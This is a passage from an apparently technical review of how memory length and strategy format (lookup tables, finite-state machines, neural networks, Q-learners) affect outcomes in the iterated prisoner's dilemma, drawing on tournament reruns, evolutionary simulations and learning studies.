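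Schmid and colleagues let three types of player compete in the donation game: memory-one players, reactive-1 players, and unconditional players, who remember nothing. A player's type determines which strategies it can try. In each learning step, one of two players tries a random strategy and adopts it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β × gain)), where β is the selection strength. After a billion steps, the average payoffs show how well each type does against each other type. The more successful types then spread through a large population in a second, slower process.

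The table gives some of their results for β = 100 and a benefit of 1. The last column compares only memory-one and reactive players:

| Cost | Memory-one with its own type | Reactive against memory-one | Reactive with its own type | Memory-one against reactive | Which type takes over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.664 | 0.566 | 0.538 | 0.559 | Memory-one |
| 0.3 | 0.322 | 0.288 | 0.267 | 0.248 | Whichever is common enough at the start |
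| 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.091 | Reactive |

Reactive players earn more than their memory-one opponents at every cost, but that doesn't always allow them to spread. At a cost of 0.1, a reactive newcomer among memory-one players earns 0.566, less than the 0.664 that memory-one players earn with each other.

At a cost of 0.5, the newcomer earns 0.142 and the others 0.135, so reactive players spread. Once they take over, everyone earns 0.114, about 16% less than before. Schmid and colleagues call this a memory dilemma because everyone would earn more if all had the larger memory, but players with a smaller memory can invade such a population.

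The result depends on the strength of selection, β. When β is 1, unconditional players take over at every cost. Memory-one players never take over when β is 10 or less, but they can at low costs when β is 1,000. Schmid and colleagues found similar dilemmas when memory-one players competed with memory-two players.

### Why fewer options can help

Players with less memory have an advantage here because they find extreme strategies more easily. If cooperation is hard to sustain, a player benefits from quickly finding a strategy that nearly always defects. An unconditional strategy has only one probability, so one in ten random strategies cooperates less than 10% of the time. A random reactive strategy is equally likely to cooperate this rarely against a constant defector, because only one of its two probabilities matters in that case.

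Against a constant defector, a memory-one player cooperates with probability x after cooperating and y after defecting, so it cooperates in a share y/(1 − x + y) of rounds. This share is below 10% only if y is less than (1 − x)/9, which has a probability of 1/18, or about 5.6%. The player therefore needs almost twice as many attempts on average to find such a strategy.

Schmid and colleagues tested this explanation by drawing four random numbers for every player. Memory-one players used all four, reactive players averaged them in pairs, and unconditional players averaged all four. An average of four random numbers is below 0.1 only about 0.1% of the time, so the unconditional players lost their advantage. The memory dilemma disappeared at every cost, but it returned when players with less memory used the most extreme of the numbers instead of the average.

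Letting players search until they found an improvement made the dilemma worse. Players with more memory tended to find small improvements, while those with less memory more often found large ones. The dilemma weakened when players could also imitate their opponents.

Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin studied groups and reached a more favourable conclusion about memory. In their public-goods game, each player decides whether to pay into a common pool, which the group then shares equally. According to Penn Today's *Game theory study suggests how memory and cooperation evolved*, they found that cooperation was easier to sustain in small groups and when players had long memories. In larger groups, a player who behaved badly was probably less likely to be punished. When memory could evolve too, memory length and cooperation increased together in small groups, each reinforcing the other.

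The two models differ in how quickly memory changes. Stewart and Plotkin let memory and strategies evolve together, so a longer memory can spread along with a successful strategy that uses it. Schmid and colleagues judge each type of memory by its average payoff over a long period of learning, which includes the payoffs from poor strategies its players try along the way. A larger set of strategies is therefore a greater disadvantage in their model.

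### Reconciling the results

Selection strengths from different models are hard to compare. In the population model at the start of this section, a strength of 1 makes a mutant with an advantage of 0.1 almost ten times as likely to take over as one with no advantage. In the learning model of Schmid and colleagues, a player with the same selection strength has a 52.5% chance of adopting a strategy that earns 0.1 more and a 47.5% chance of adopting one that earns 0.1 less. Learning at this strength is close to random, so the success of unconditional players in that model doesn't contradict the benefits of memory that Hilbe and colleagues found at a strength of 1.

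It also does not contradict Sun and colleagues' results for weak selection. Even at the lowest selection strength that Schmid and colleagues tested, two memory-one players usually earned more together than two players of either other type. Longer memory can therefore help a population in which everyone has it, but still lose when players with shorter memories are present.

How a model generates new strategies can matter as much as how it selects them. When Baek and colleagues drew more probabilities close to 0 and 1, cooperation among memory-one players rose only slightly at an error rate of 1%, but much more at 0.01% when costs were intermediate. Frequent errors make players behave inconsistently even if their strategies are consistent. Nowak used an error rate of 0.01% in most simulations and found that drawing probabilities evenly between 0 and 1 greatly reduced payoffs.

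Drawing strategies evenly at random can also favour strange ones. In one of Baek and colleagues' calculations, the most favoured memory-one strategy at intermediate costs cooperates only after being exploited. Always Defect would earn more against it, but a random draw almost never produces exactly Always Defect. A list of strategies that could invade is therefore a poor guide to what evolves, unless it includes how often each one appears.

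Most of these models also include no payoff penalty for memory. Stewart and Plotkin found that longer memories often evolved even with such a penalty, but the results of Schmid and colleagues suggest that a small one could matter. At a cooperation cost of 0.1, a memory-one newcomer among reactive players earns only 0.021 more per round than the reactive players earn with each other. If the extra memory carried a penalty of 0.05 per round, memory-one players could no longer spread from small numbers. They could still persist if they were already common, because they earn 0.098 more with each other than a reactive newcomer earns against them.

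## Which representations win tournaments?

In a computer tournament, strategies play without access to their opponents' rules. Each strategy usually plays every other one, and the highest average score wins. Trained lookup tables, finite state machines and neural networks took the top places in later tournaments with more entrants, although the best-known early ones had seemed to show that remembering one move is enough.

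### What Tit for Tat's victories showed

In 1979 Robert Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs that could play it. He received 14. Each played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a player who moved at random. Tit for Tat, the simplest of the 14, won with 504 points per match, or 2.52 per round. It also won a second tournament, which Axelrod held after publishing his analysis of the first. The second tournament had 63 programs, and the players didn't know how long each match would last.

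Axelrod concluded that a good strategy never defects first, reciprocates both cooperation and defection, doesn't try to outscore its opponent and isn't too clever. Many readers took the results as evidence that Tit for Tat is a good strategy in general.

*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the scores from the first tournament. The top eight programs never defected first, so they earned about 600 points against each other. Their totals differed mostly because of their results against two programs, entered by Downing and Graaskamp, that Axelrod called kingmakers. Tit for Tat earned 597 points against each, while Grim, which never cooperates again once its opponent defects, earned only 207 and 307.

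Without the matches against these two programs, Tit for Tat has the lowest total of the eight, with 6,374 points from 13 matches. Nydegger, a strategy that uses the last three rounds, becomes the leader with 6,697.

The tournament format also affected which program won. Rapoport and colleagues divided the 15 players into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways and let the group winners play a final. Tit for Tat reached the final in 42% of these tournaments, more often than any other program, but won only 11%. The program by Tideman and Chieruzzi won 30%.

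### Rerunning the second tournament

The code for Axelrod's first tournament is lost, but the 63 programs from the second survive. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) made the Fortran code run on modern computers and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. As in the original, each pair played five matches of between 63 and 308 rounds.

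Tit for Tat averaged 2.878 points per round and won 63% of the reruns. Otto Borufsen's entry, which came third in the original, averaged 2.861 and won 31%. Tit for Tat's win in Axelrod's tournament was therefore the most likely result, but a more complicated strategy could easily have won with different random numbers. Borufsen's program plays much like Tit for Tat, but it can also escape from mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds it checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and it switches to defection if the opponent seems random or very uncooperative.

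Most other programs finished close to their original ranks. The main exception near the top was Danny Champion's program, which fell from second to twelfth. Knight and colleagues found and fixed a bug that could carry over a count of the opponent's cooperations from one match to the next. Nobody knows whether it affected the original result.

The other strategies in the tournament suited Tit for Tat. Players cooperated in 75% of moves, and many entrants had designed their programs with the first tournament's results in mind. To test how robust Tit for Tat's victory was, Knight and colleagues added every possible group of one to four strategies from the 209 in the Axelrod library that had not taken part. Tit for Tat won 85% of the tournaments with one added strategy and between 61% and 75% of those with two, three or four. Each tournament's result was an average over many repetitions, so these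 percentages mostly reflect which strategies took part and are not comparable with the 63% above.

Tit for Tat did lose first place when the changes were larger. When the researchers added the strategies from a tournament by Stewart and Plotkin, a generous memory-one strategy won and Tit for Tat came fourth. With an error rate of 1%, Borufsen's program finished tenth, ahead of Tit for Tat.

### Training strategies to win

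Axelrod's entrants wrote their strategies by hand. Harper and colleagues instead chose a format, such as a table or a machine, and let a computer search for a version that scored well against strategies in the Axelrod library.

For most formats they used an evolutionary algorithm, whose default settings were:

1. Start with 40 candidates.
2. Play each candidate against the training opponents many times and calculate its average score.
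3. Keep the ten best and replace the rest with altered and recombined copies, using a mutation rate of 10%.
4. Repeat for 500 generations.

A particle swarm algorithm optimised the tables of probabilities. It treats each candidate table as a point in the space of possible probabilities and moves it towards the best points that that candidate and the others have found so far.

The trained strategies then entered a tournament of 176 strategies, 53 of which used randomness. Each match lasted 200 rounds, and the researchers repeated the tournament 50,000 times. Players didn't know how long a match would last or who their opponent was, and they couldn't carry information between matches.

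### Results without errors

The 11 highest-scoring strategies were all trained. The table shows nine of them and DBS, the best untrained strategy. It omits the other two, which were trained with execution errors.

| Strategy | What the training set | Average score per round |
|---|---|---|
| Table with opening moves | 64 moves | 2.955 |
| Five-state hidden Markov model | 45 free probabilities | 2.954 |
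| 16-state machine | 32 moves and 32 next states | 2.952 |
| Table of probabilities with opening moves | 64 probabilities | 2.938 |
| Smaller table of probabilities | 8 probabilities | 2.912 |
| Network with five hidden nodes | 95 weights and biases | 2.912 |
| Four-state machine | 8 moves and 8 next states | 2.910 |
| Network with ten hidden nodes | 190 weights and biases | 2.907 |
| Memory-one strategy | 4 probabilities | 2.901 |
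| DBS | Nothing | 2.857 |

The top three are almost equal. The table leads the 16-state machine by 0.6 points in a match of 200 rounds, and their average ranks were 2.2 and 2.5. Harper and colleagues conclude that the choice of format was not critical here. They also suggest that the table's first place shows that it summarizes the history efficiently, but a lead this small is weak evidence for that.

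Some of the smaller gaps must come from the training rather than the format. A table of definite moves is a special case of a table of probabilities, so the best possible table of probabilities would score at least as well as the winner, but the one the search found scored 0.017 less. A network with ten nodes can do everything that one with five can, but the larger network scored slightly lower.

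More memory brought a modest gain. The 64-move table scored 0.054 more per round than the trained memory-one strategy, or about 11 points per match. The memory-one strategy scored 0.044 more per round than DBS, the best human-designed strategy, so choosing its four probabilities well added almost as much as the table's extra memory.

Part of the benefit came from remembering how the match began. The smaller table of probabilities uses the opponent's first move as well as each player's last move, and it scored 0.011 more than the memory-one strategy. Harper and colleagues generally found that tables with opening moves did better than those without. The trained machines can also remember the opening indefinitely. The researchers listed the 16-state machine's memory depth as 16, but the algorithm in the third section later showed that it is infinite.

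The best strategies scored well without beating many opponents. They never defected first, but they retaliated quickly. The 64-move table outscored its opponent in about 48 of 175 matches, whereas Always Defect did so in about 162 and an extortionate memory-one strategy in about 151. Neither Always Defect nor the extortionate strategy was among the 15 highest scorers, because a player can win a match by gaining 5 points to 0 in one round and then earn only 1 point in each remaining round.

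### Results when players make mistakes

Harper and colleagues ran a second tournament in which each move had a 5% chance of being reversed. DBS came first with a score of 2.573, winning most of the 50,000 runs and never finishing below third. Tsz-Chiu Au and Dana Nau designed it for noisy games. It builds a model of the opponent to estimate whether an unexpected defection was an accident, and takes about six times as much computing time as the best trained machine. With its standard settings, DBS didn't win at an error rate of 1%.

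A five-node network (2.534) and a 16-state machine (2.515) came next, both trained with errors. The table of probabilities trained with errors came eleventh with 2.371, behind several strategies trained without errors, including the four-state machine (2.393) and the hidden Markov model (2.392). The winner of the error-free tournament was not in the top 15.

The next table separates the effect of the format from the effect of the training:

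| Format | Errors in training | Score without errors | Score with 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-node network | None | 2.912 | 2.410 |
| Five-node network | 5% | 2.864 | 2.534 |
| 16-state machine | None | 2.952 | 2.375 |
| 16-state machine | 5% | 2.919 | 2.515 |
| 64-row table of probabilities | None | 2.938 | Below 2.35 |
| 64-row table of probabilities | 5% | Below 2.85 | 2.371 |

Training with errors raised the network's noisy score by 0.124 and the machine's by 0.140. Both gains are more than twice the gap between the trained memory-one strategy and the best table in the error-free tournament. It also lowered their scores without errors, by 0.048 for the network and 0.033 for the machine.

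Harper and colleagues attribute the tables' poor results to how little of the recent past they contain. The last two rounds have to show whether the opponent is testing the player, apologizing or retaliating, and errors now produce the same patterns. Suppose both players cooperated two rounds ago and the opponent then defected. The table gives the same response whether this was the opponent's second defection in 100 rounds or the fortieth. The network's inputs include the opponent's total number of defections, so it can respond differently. A machine can use its states to keep track of earlier defections.

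Errors also lead to lookups in the wrong row of the table. At an error rate of 5%, at least one of the four recent moves is an accident 18.5% of the time. There is also a 9.75% chance that at least one of the opponent's first two moves was an accident, and every later lookup in the match then relies on a false impression of the opponent.

The researchers also say that a noisy game requires more parameters, but their results suggest that what a strategy remembers matters more than how many parameters it has. The four-state machine, which is defined by only eight moves and eight next states, scored higher than the 64-row table, even though the table had trained with errors and the machine had not.

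The case against tables still rests mainly on one example. The noise-trained table used probabilities and came from the particle swarm, while the noise-trained network and machine came from the evolutionary algorithm. A noise-trained table of definite moves would have made a fairer comparison, but Harper and colleagues did not enter one. The search alone probably doesn't explain a gap of more than 0.14, since the swarm's table was only 0.017 behind the evolved one when there were no errors.

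### How much depends on familiar opponents

Most opponents in these tournaments came from the same collection as the training opponents, so a strategy could do well by learning how particular members of that collection behave. One rule in the winning table, described in the second section, may be an example. It treats an opponent who opened with two defections better than one who opened with one. There is no obvious general reason for this, and the rule may identify strategies in the collection that are easy to exploit.

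The collection is also an arbitrary sample. It includes ten versions of Go By Majority, five of Generous Tit for Tat and five players that move at random with different probabilities. Each counts as much in an average score as a completely different strategy. Training did not cover the whole collection, however, because most of the trained strategies came from an earlier version of the library, which lacked DBS and several other opponents.

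The reconstruction of Axelrod's tournament is a partial test against unfamiliar opponents. Knight and colleagues combined the 63 old programs with the 209 library strategies. The 64-move table won again with a score of 2.802, and the hidden Markov model came second with 2.788. Trained strategies took 11 of the top 13 places, so their success wasn't limited to the opponents they had trained against.

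But the new opponents reduced their advantage. Omega Tit for Tat, a hand-designed strategy that can break out of cycles of retaliation, came twelfth when only the library strategies played. Once the old programs joined, it rose to third with a score of 2.786, ahead of every trained network and machine. More than three-quarters of the strategies in this tournament still came from the library, so a stricter test would use only new opponents.

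Harper and colleagues also chose the inputs to the tables and networks by hand. They tried several combinations of opening and recent moves for the tables before settling on two of each, and they selected 17 inputs for the network. For machines and hidden Markov models, they chose only the number of states. The results therefore compare the formats together with these choices, and a network with different inputs might have ranked higher or lower.

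The researchers also didn't look for the smallest version of each format that would do well, and they note that fewer nodes, inputs or states might be enough. The 16-state machine never uses two of its states, and the four-state machine scored only 0.042 less. These results don't show where between four and 14 states the improvement stops.

### Thousands of random tournaments

Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, varied who took part. In each of 11,420 trials they drew between 3 and 195 strategies from the library at random and chose a match length between 1 and 200 rounds. They ranked strategies by the share of their rivals that finished ahead of them. The medians for tournaments without errors were:

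| Strategy | Share of rivals ahead |
|---|---|
| Five-state hidden Markov model | 0.7% |
| 16-state machine | 1.0% |
| Table with opening moves | 1.1% |
| Network with ten hidden nodes | 2.9% |
| Four-state machine | 4.9% |
| Trained memory-one strategy | 5.0% |
| Tit for Tat | 34% |

The top three are the same as before, in a different order, so their success did not depend on one particular set of entrants. But all the strategies came from the library, so the top three were not tested against new opponents.

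Short matches favoured much simpler strategies. In another set of tournaments, each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round. The researchers drew that chance from between 0 and 1, so many matches lasted only a round or two. Always Defect ranked second across these tournaments, with a median of 1.4%, and none of the strategies from Harper and colleagues made the top 15.

Glynatsi and colleagues later focused on tournaments in which the chance of an error or of the match ending was at most 10%. DBS ranked first with errors, and the 16-state machine that had trained with errors ranked first when the length was uncertain. Both had a median rank of zero, or first place. This shows that DBS won at least half of the tournaments it entered, although Glynatsi and colleagues conclude from it that DBS won them all.

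They used these results to revise Axelrod's advice. They agree that players should reciprocate and should avoid defecting first if matches are long or free of errors. But they find that being a little envious helps and that cleverness is fine. They also advise players to adapt to their surroundings, because strategies did best when they cooperated about as often as the average player in the tournament.

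The last rule is only a rough guide. Tit for Tat won the reconstructed second tournament while cooperating in 92% of its moves, compared with an average of 75%. In the tournament with 272 strategies, the winning table cooperated in 76% of its moves, compared with an average of 63%. A strategy's cooperation rate also depends on how its opponents behave, so a designer can't expect to improve a strategy just by having it cooperate at the average rate.

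### Entering every possible strategy

Another way to avoid an arbitrary collection is to include every strategy of a given size. *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kretz, 2018) does this for deterministic strategies that remember up to three of the opponent's moves. Such a strategy specifies a response for each history of opponent's moves it can remember, with one history in the first round, two in the second, four in the third and eight in all later rounds. These 15 choices give 2¹⁵, or 32,768, strategies and about 537 million pairs, including each strategy's match against itself.

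Kretz identified two kinds of winner. One was the strategy with the highest total score against all the others. The other came from an elimination tournament, which removed every strategy with a below-average score, recalculated the scores among those left, and continued until one strategy remained or all the survivors were equal. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the long-run winners were:

| What players remember | Number of strategies | Highest total score | Elimination winner |
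|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's last move | 8 | Always Defect | Always Defect |
| Both players' last moves | 32 | Always Defect | Grim and Tit for Tat |
| Opponent's last two moves | 128 | Opens like Tit for Tat, then cooperates only after CD | Opens with D, C, then cooperates only after CD |
| Opponent's last three moves | 32,768 | Opens with three defections, then cooperates only after CCD or DDD | 74 strategies, including Tit for Tat |

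Most of these results are a poor guide to choosing a strategy for a real tournament, because a complete set contains many opponents that respond strangely or not at all, and players gain by defecting against them. Elimination removes many of these opponents, so cooperative strategies do better in the last column.

The winners also change with the payoffs. Kretz tested 17 sets of payoffs. If players remember only the opponent's last move, lowering the temptation payoff from 5 to 4 makes Tit for Tat the elimination winner instead of Always Defect. Excluding matches between copies of the same strategy then makes Always Defect win again. In Kretz's tests, cooperative strategies tended to do better as memory increased. In a larger set of strategies, a cooperative strategy has more partners similar to itself, so excluding matches against copies matters less.

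The results for three remembered moves are preliminary. With some payoffs the winners were still changing after 30,000 rounds, and Kretz could not rule out numerical errors. The winners in the table stopped changing after 678 rounds. The method can't handle much longer memories, because four remembered moves already give more than two billion strategies and about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pairs of strategies.

### From tournaments to populations

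A tournament score weights a match against a copy the same as any other match, but as a strategy spreads through a population, it meets its own copies more often. Knight and colleagues studied this in 2018 by pairing 164 library strategies in populations of 2 to 14 players. In each step, one player reproduced with probability proportional to its total score, and its offspring replaced a randomly chosen player. There was no mutation, so one of the two strategies eventually took over.

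The strategies trained for tournaments were the best invaders. In a population of 14, a single newcomer with no advantage has a 1 in 14 chance of taking over, or 7.1%. The 16-state machine averaged 21.0% across all opponents, the 64-move table 20.1% and the hidden Markov model 19.7%. The trained memory-one strategy was close behind at 19.2%, although memory-one strategies generally did worse than those with longer memories.

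Defending a population against other strategies required different behavior. Knight and colleagues trained three machines to take over populations in which half the players used the machine and half used another strategy. Two of the machines, both with 16 states, developed a handshake, an opening sequence of moves that lets players recognize others using the same machine. One opens with C, C, D and cooperates with opponents that do the same, but eventually defects against almost everyone else. When 13 players used this machine and one used another strategy, the machine took over 99.7% of the time. A strategy with no advantage would do so 92.9% of the time.

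To use a handshake, a player has to remember for the rest of the match whether the opponent opened with the right signal. A machine can do this by moving to a different set of states, and a table can do it if its rows include the opening moves. A memory-one strategy has much less room for such a signal. When Knight and colleagues trained memory-one strategies for the same task, they usually got Grim, which in effect uses unbroken cooperation as its signal.

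When two copies of the machine meet, both open with the handshake C, C, D, and each loses only 2 points compared with full cooperation. Against other strategies, the defection can provoke retaliation that lasts for the rest of the match. The machine therefore ranked only 46th as an invader in populations of 14, although it ranked second at resisting invasion.

The smallest populations gave misleading results. In a population of two, neither player meets a copy of itself, so a strategy succeeds by outscoring its one opponent. Always Defect ranked second as an invader in populations of two but 101st in populations of 14, and an extortionate memory-one strategy fell from 16th to 145th.

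Knight and colleagues suggest that execution errors, which these simulations did not include, could make the handshakes unreliable. If each move had a 5% chance of going wrong, two copies would complete the three-move handshake without a mistake only 74% of the time.

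## What does more memory cost to train?

A player who remembers both players' moves from the last three rounds has 64 situations to respond to, 16 times as many as a player who remembers one round. Training the longer memory takes more work because there are more candidate strategies to search and most of the situations rarely come up. Calculating a best response without trial and error can also be hard. Running the finished strategy usually takes little computation.

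### Searching a larger space

There are 2⁶⁴ memory-three tables, but with the default settings from the previous section, Harper and colleagues' search tries only about 15,000 candidates. This can be enough because the search alters good candidates and keeps the improvements. A memory-three table has 64 rows to change, compared with four in a memory-one table. Each extra round of memory raises the number of possible tables to the fourth power but only quadruples the number of rows, so if single changes keep raising the score, each step takes about four times as much work.

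Against Tit for Tat, single changes do keep raising the score. The table below starts with Always Defect and changes one row at a time. The player opens with D throughout:

| Moves after CC, CD, DC, DD | Outcomes that repeat | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| D, D, D, D | DD | 1 |
| D, D, C, D | DC, CD | 2.5 |
| D, C, C, D | DC, CD, CC | 2.67 |
| C, C, C, D | CC | 3 |

Changing the CC row first would achieve nothing, because the two players would never both cooperate. Grim is harder to learn against, since a player who opens with D can't recover no matter how many rows it changes. To earn 3 per round, the player has to change both the opening move and the CC row, and changing only one gains little or nothing.

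### Waiting for rare histories

A player who learns from play can improve a row only when that row comes up. Suppose each of two players cooperates in 95% of rounds, whatever has happened before. In a match of 200 rounds, a memory-three player looks up 197 histories:

| Defections among the six remembered moves | Number of such rows | How often each row comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 145 times per match |
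| 1 | 6 | 7.6 times per match |
| 2 | 15 | Once in 2.5 matches |
| 3 | 20 | Once in 47 matches |
| 4 | 15 | Once in 900 matches |
| 5 | 6 | Once in 17,100 matches |
| 6 | 1 | Once in 325,000 matches |

A typical match uses only about 12 of the 64 rows. With one round of memory, the rarest row (DD) appears in about half of all matches. Each further round of memory makes the rarest row about 400 times rarer.

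Players who respond to each other produce a different pattern. After a single error, two Tit for Tat players alternate between CD and DC, so two of the rows with three defections come up constantly. If neither player ever makes a mistake or defects first, 63 of the 64 rows never come up after the opening.

Rare rows matter little while the opponents stay the same, but they contain the player's responses to repeated defection. If one of these rows happens to contain C because training never reached it, a new opponent may find a way to exploit it repeatedly.

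The frequency of a history also determines how fast a player learns to respond to it. Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2023), in *Learning in Multi-Memory Games Triggers Complex Dynamics Diverging from Nash Equilibrium*, study players who gradually shift towards the moves that pay best after each remembered history. For very small steps, their equations give

speed of change = share of rounds with this history × current probability of the move × advantage of the move

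The advantage is how much more the move earns, now and later, than the player's average choice after that history. In the example above, the row without defections comes up 19⁶ (about 47 million) times as often as the row with six. If the probabilities and advantages are equal in both rows, the player learns about 47 million times faster in the row without defections.

Someone who knows both strategies can calculate payoffs instead of waiting for them. Fujimoto and colleagues describe a second method, which measures how the long-run payoff responds to a small change in each probability, and prove that it follows the same path as the first when the steps are very small. This method also needs much more computation as memory gets longer. Each step takes eight measurements with one round of memory and 128 with three. Each measurement requires the stationary distribution of a Markov chain, which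 has 4 states with one round and 64 with three. Standard methods for finding it take time proportional to the cube of the number of states, so a step takes about 65,000 times as long with three rounds as with one.

### Tables and networks that learn from play

Q-learning is a common method for learning from play. The player keeps an estimate, Q, of the long-run value of each move after each remembered history. That makes eight estimates with one round of memory and 128 with three. After playing move a in history s, the player updates one of them:

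new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [payoff + γ × best Q after the new history − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate, and γ is the weight on future payoffs. Suppose the estimate for defecting after CC is 10, the player defects and earns 5, and the highest estimate after DC is 12. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 10 + 0.1 × (5 + 10.8 − 10) = 10.58. At this learning rate, an estimate needs about seven updates to move halfway to a fixed target. For the rarest row in the example above, seven updates would take over two million matches.

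Players therefore explore by sometimes choosing a move at random. If both players always chose at random, each of the 128 combinations would come up about 1.5 times per match, but each player would be learning about an opponent who doesn't respond to its moves. Against a random opponent, defecting earns an average of 3 and cooperating earns 1.5, so defection looks best after every history.

*Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) compared Q-learners that used lookup tables with ones that used recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network updates an internal state after each round and can in theory carry information from any point in the past. All the learners found optimal play against Tit for Tat. They had more trouble against other learners, because each opponent kept changing. The players that did best in these games used lookup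 tables, longer history windows and longer exploration.

So a longer memory was worth the extra training in these experiments, but a potentially unlimited one was not. A recurrent network has to learn both what to remember and how to respond, whereas a table's designer chooses in advance what it remembers. Networks and training methods have improved much since 1996, so the result is weak evidence about how a modern network would compare.

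The best memory length also depends on the opponent. In *Mixed Memory Q-Learner*, an undergraduate thesis, Dollbo (2021) tested Q-learners that remember different numbers of the opponent's moves and found that no single length was best against every opponent. Dollbo then built a learner that can change its memory length during play and recognize opponents from earlier matches. It scored better against certain opponents but didn't learn to cooperate with cooperative ones.

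Modern networks are much larger than the tables in these experiments. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) trains several kinds of memory on tasks other than this game, using the same learner, exploration and update schedule for each. Its recurrent network has 1.8 to 2.0 million parameters, and its full-history transformer, which uses attention to draw on every earlier step, has 3.1 to 3.3 million. A Q-learning table with ten rounds of memory is similar in size, with about 2.1 million estimates. The table learns each estimate separately, while an update to a network also changes its response to similar histories. This means a network can respond sensibly to a history that was not in its training, but learning about one history can also worsen its response to another.

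### When only the format changes

Evolutionary experiments show the effect of format more directly. In *Understanding representational sensitivity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with fingerprints*, Ashlock, Kim and Leahy (2006) evolved players in several formats, including lookup tables, neural networks, Markov chains and finite-state machines. Cooperation ranged from 0% to over 90% depending on the format. They compared the more complex players by their "fingerprints", which describe how a strategy behaves regardless of its format.

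Small changes of format may matter much less. Ashlock and colleagues used both Moore and Mealy machines in their study of partner choice and got broadly similar results. They also point out that a small population can explore only a few strategies, so what evolves depends partly on the strategies it starts with. A format can affect the outcome by influencing which strategies those are, even if another format could represent the same behaviour.

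Changing the size of a format can also change what evolves. Kim and Ashlock (2017), in *Changing Resources Available to Game Playing Agents*, studied this in four formats, after raising the question in *The impact of varying resources available to Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma agents* (Ashlock and Kim, 2013). Players with different amounts of information or computing resources differed in how much they cooperated and in how cooperation changed as they evolved. Markov chains were the most sensitive to these differences, and lookup tables and neural networks were the least. Players' internal resources also affected how well they competed and how quickly they became cooperative.

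Finocchiaro and Mathias, in *Evolutionary Optimization of Cooperative Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used one genetic algorithm to evolve four formats:

- a 64-row table covering both players' last three moves
- an eight-row table covering only the opponent's last three moves
- a table with the same eight rows, but with probabilities of cooperating
- a 16-state Mealy machine

Each run lasted 5,000 generations. The evolved players then competed in tournaments that also included 17 standard strategies. The two tables of definite moves tended to score highest, and the machines scored much lower on average.

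Finocchiaro and Mathias suggest that the 64-row table did well because it contains more information about the game. Extra information can't explain why the eight-row table of definite moves did better than the table of probabilities, since both use the same information. The search method probably contributed, because one mutation can change a definite move from D to C, while a mutation usually changes a probability only slightly.

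The formats also differ before training begins. Against an opponent who always cooperates, a random player has about a 16% chance of cooperating in every round if it uses the eight-row table, 9% if it uses the 64-row table and 5% if it uses the machine. A player with random probabilities almost never cooperates in every round. The machine has the lowest chance of the three because it may pass through many states before it repeats, and it must cooperate in all of them. This initial difference may not matter much after 5,000 generations.

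Recombination is another likely problem for machines. The algorithm creates new players by joining part of one parent's description to part of another's. State 5 may mean "the opponent has just defected" in one machine and something different in another, so joining two good machines can produce one that behaves like neither. In a table, row 20 refers to the same history in both parents, so a good response still makes sense in the new player.

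The machines' scores varied more than those of the other formats, and the best machines were much more competitive than the average ones. This helps reconcile the result with Harper and colleagues' tournament, where a 16-state machine almost matched the best table. A machine can do as well as a table, but finding a good one may take more training runs.

Errors changed the results here too. Finocchiaro and Mathias trained some players to value cooperation or their opponent's score as well as their own score. Among these players, machines held up better than the other formats when both training and testing had a 5% error rate.

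### Where two learners end up

Training can also end at a strategy that earns less than another the players could have learned. *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game* (Komatsu, 2026) describes a result by Usui and Ueda about identical memory-one players whose Q estimates are correct for each other's current strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such players can always get stuck at Always Defect, and under certain conditions they can also settle on Grim or Win-Stay Lose-Shift.

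With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Grim qualifies if γ is greater than 1/2, as in the first section. Win-Stay Lose-Shift never qualifies, because a defector earns 5 and then 1 instead of 3 and 3. Both sequences add up to 6, but γ gives the earlier payoff more weight. These conditions leave out exploration, which acts like execution errors and would repeatedly trigger Grim's punishment.

Komatsu then tested Q-learners in a harmony game, where cooperating always pays the individual more. The payoffs were 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for a lone defector, 1 for a lone cooperator and 0 for mutual defection. The table shows what both players learned in 1,000 trials, leaving out trials in which they learned different strategies:

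| Strategy favoured by the starting estimates | Random moves at the start | Always Cooperate | Win-Stay Lose-Shift | Cooperate only after DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 2% | 823 | 64 | 13 |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | 2% | 1 | 999 | 0 |
| Cooperate only after DD | 2% | 0 | 7 | 993 |

Two players who cooperate only after DD alternate between CC and DD and average 1.5, half of what they could earn. Players who started with this strategy and explored little nearly always kept it. Players who began by moving at random always learned to cooperate, whatever their starting estimates. Komatsu attributes this to the random opponent, which makes the best move in a single round look best after every history. That move is C in the harmony game but D in the prisoner's dilemma.

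This seems at odds with Sandholm and Crites's finding that longer exploration helped. Exploration makes opponents look unresponsive, but it also lets players discover what happens after rare histories. Which effect matters more may depend on how quickly exploration fades and whether the players keep learning afterwards.

Learners sometimes cooperate for a long time without any memory, which makes it harder to tell what memory contributes. A player without memory can't punish a defection, so this cooperation is not an equilibrium. An earlier analysis found that memoryless Q-learners could settle into a cycle of mutual cooperation and mutual defection if they rarely explored. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) argues against this analysis because it assumes a learning rate close to zero. In the paper's simulations, lowering the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.005 made cooperation harder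 to sustain. The decline towards defection can still be very slow when there is little to gain from defecting, so slow learning may look like stable cooperation if an experiment ends too early.

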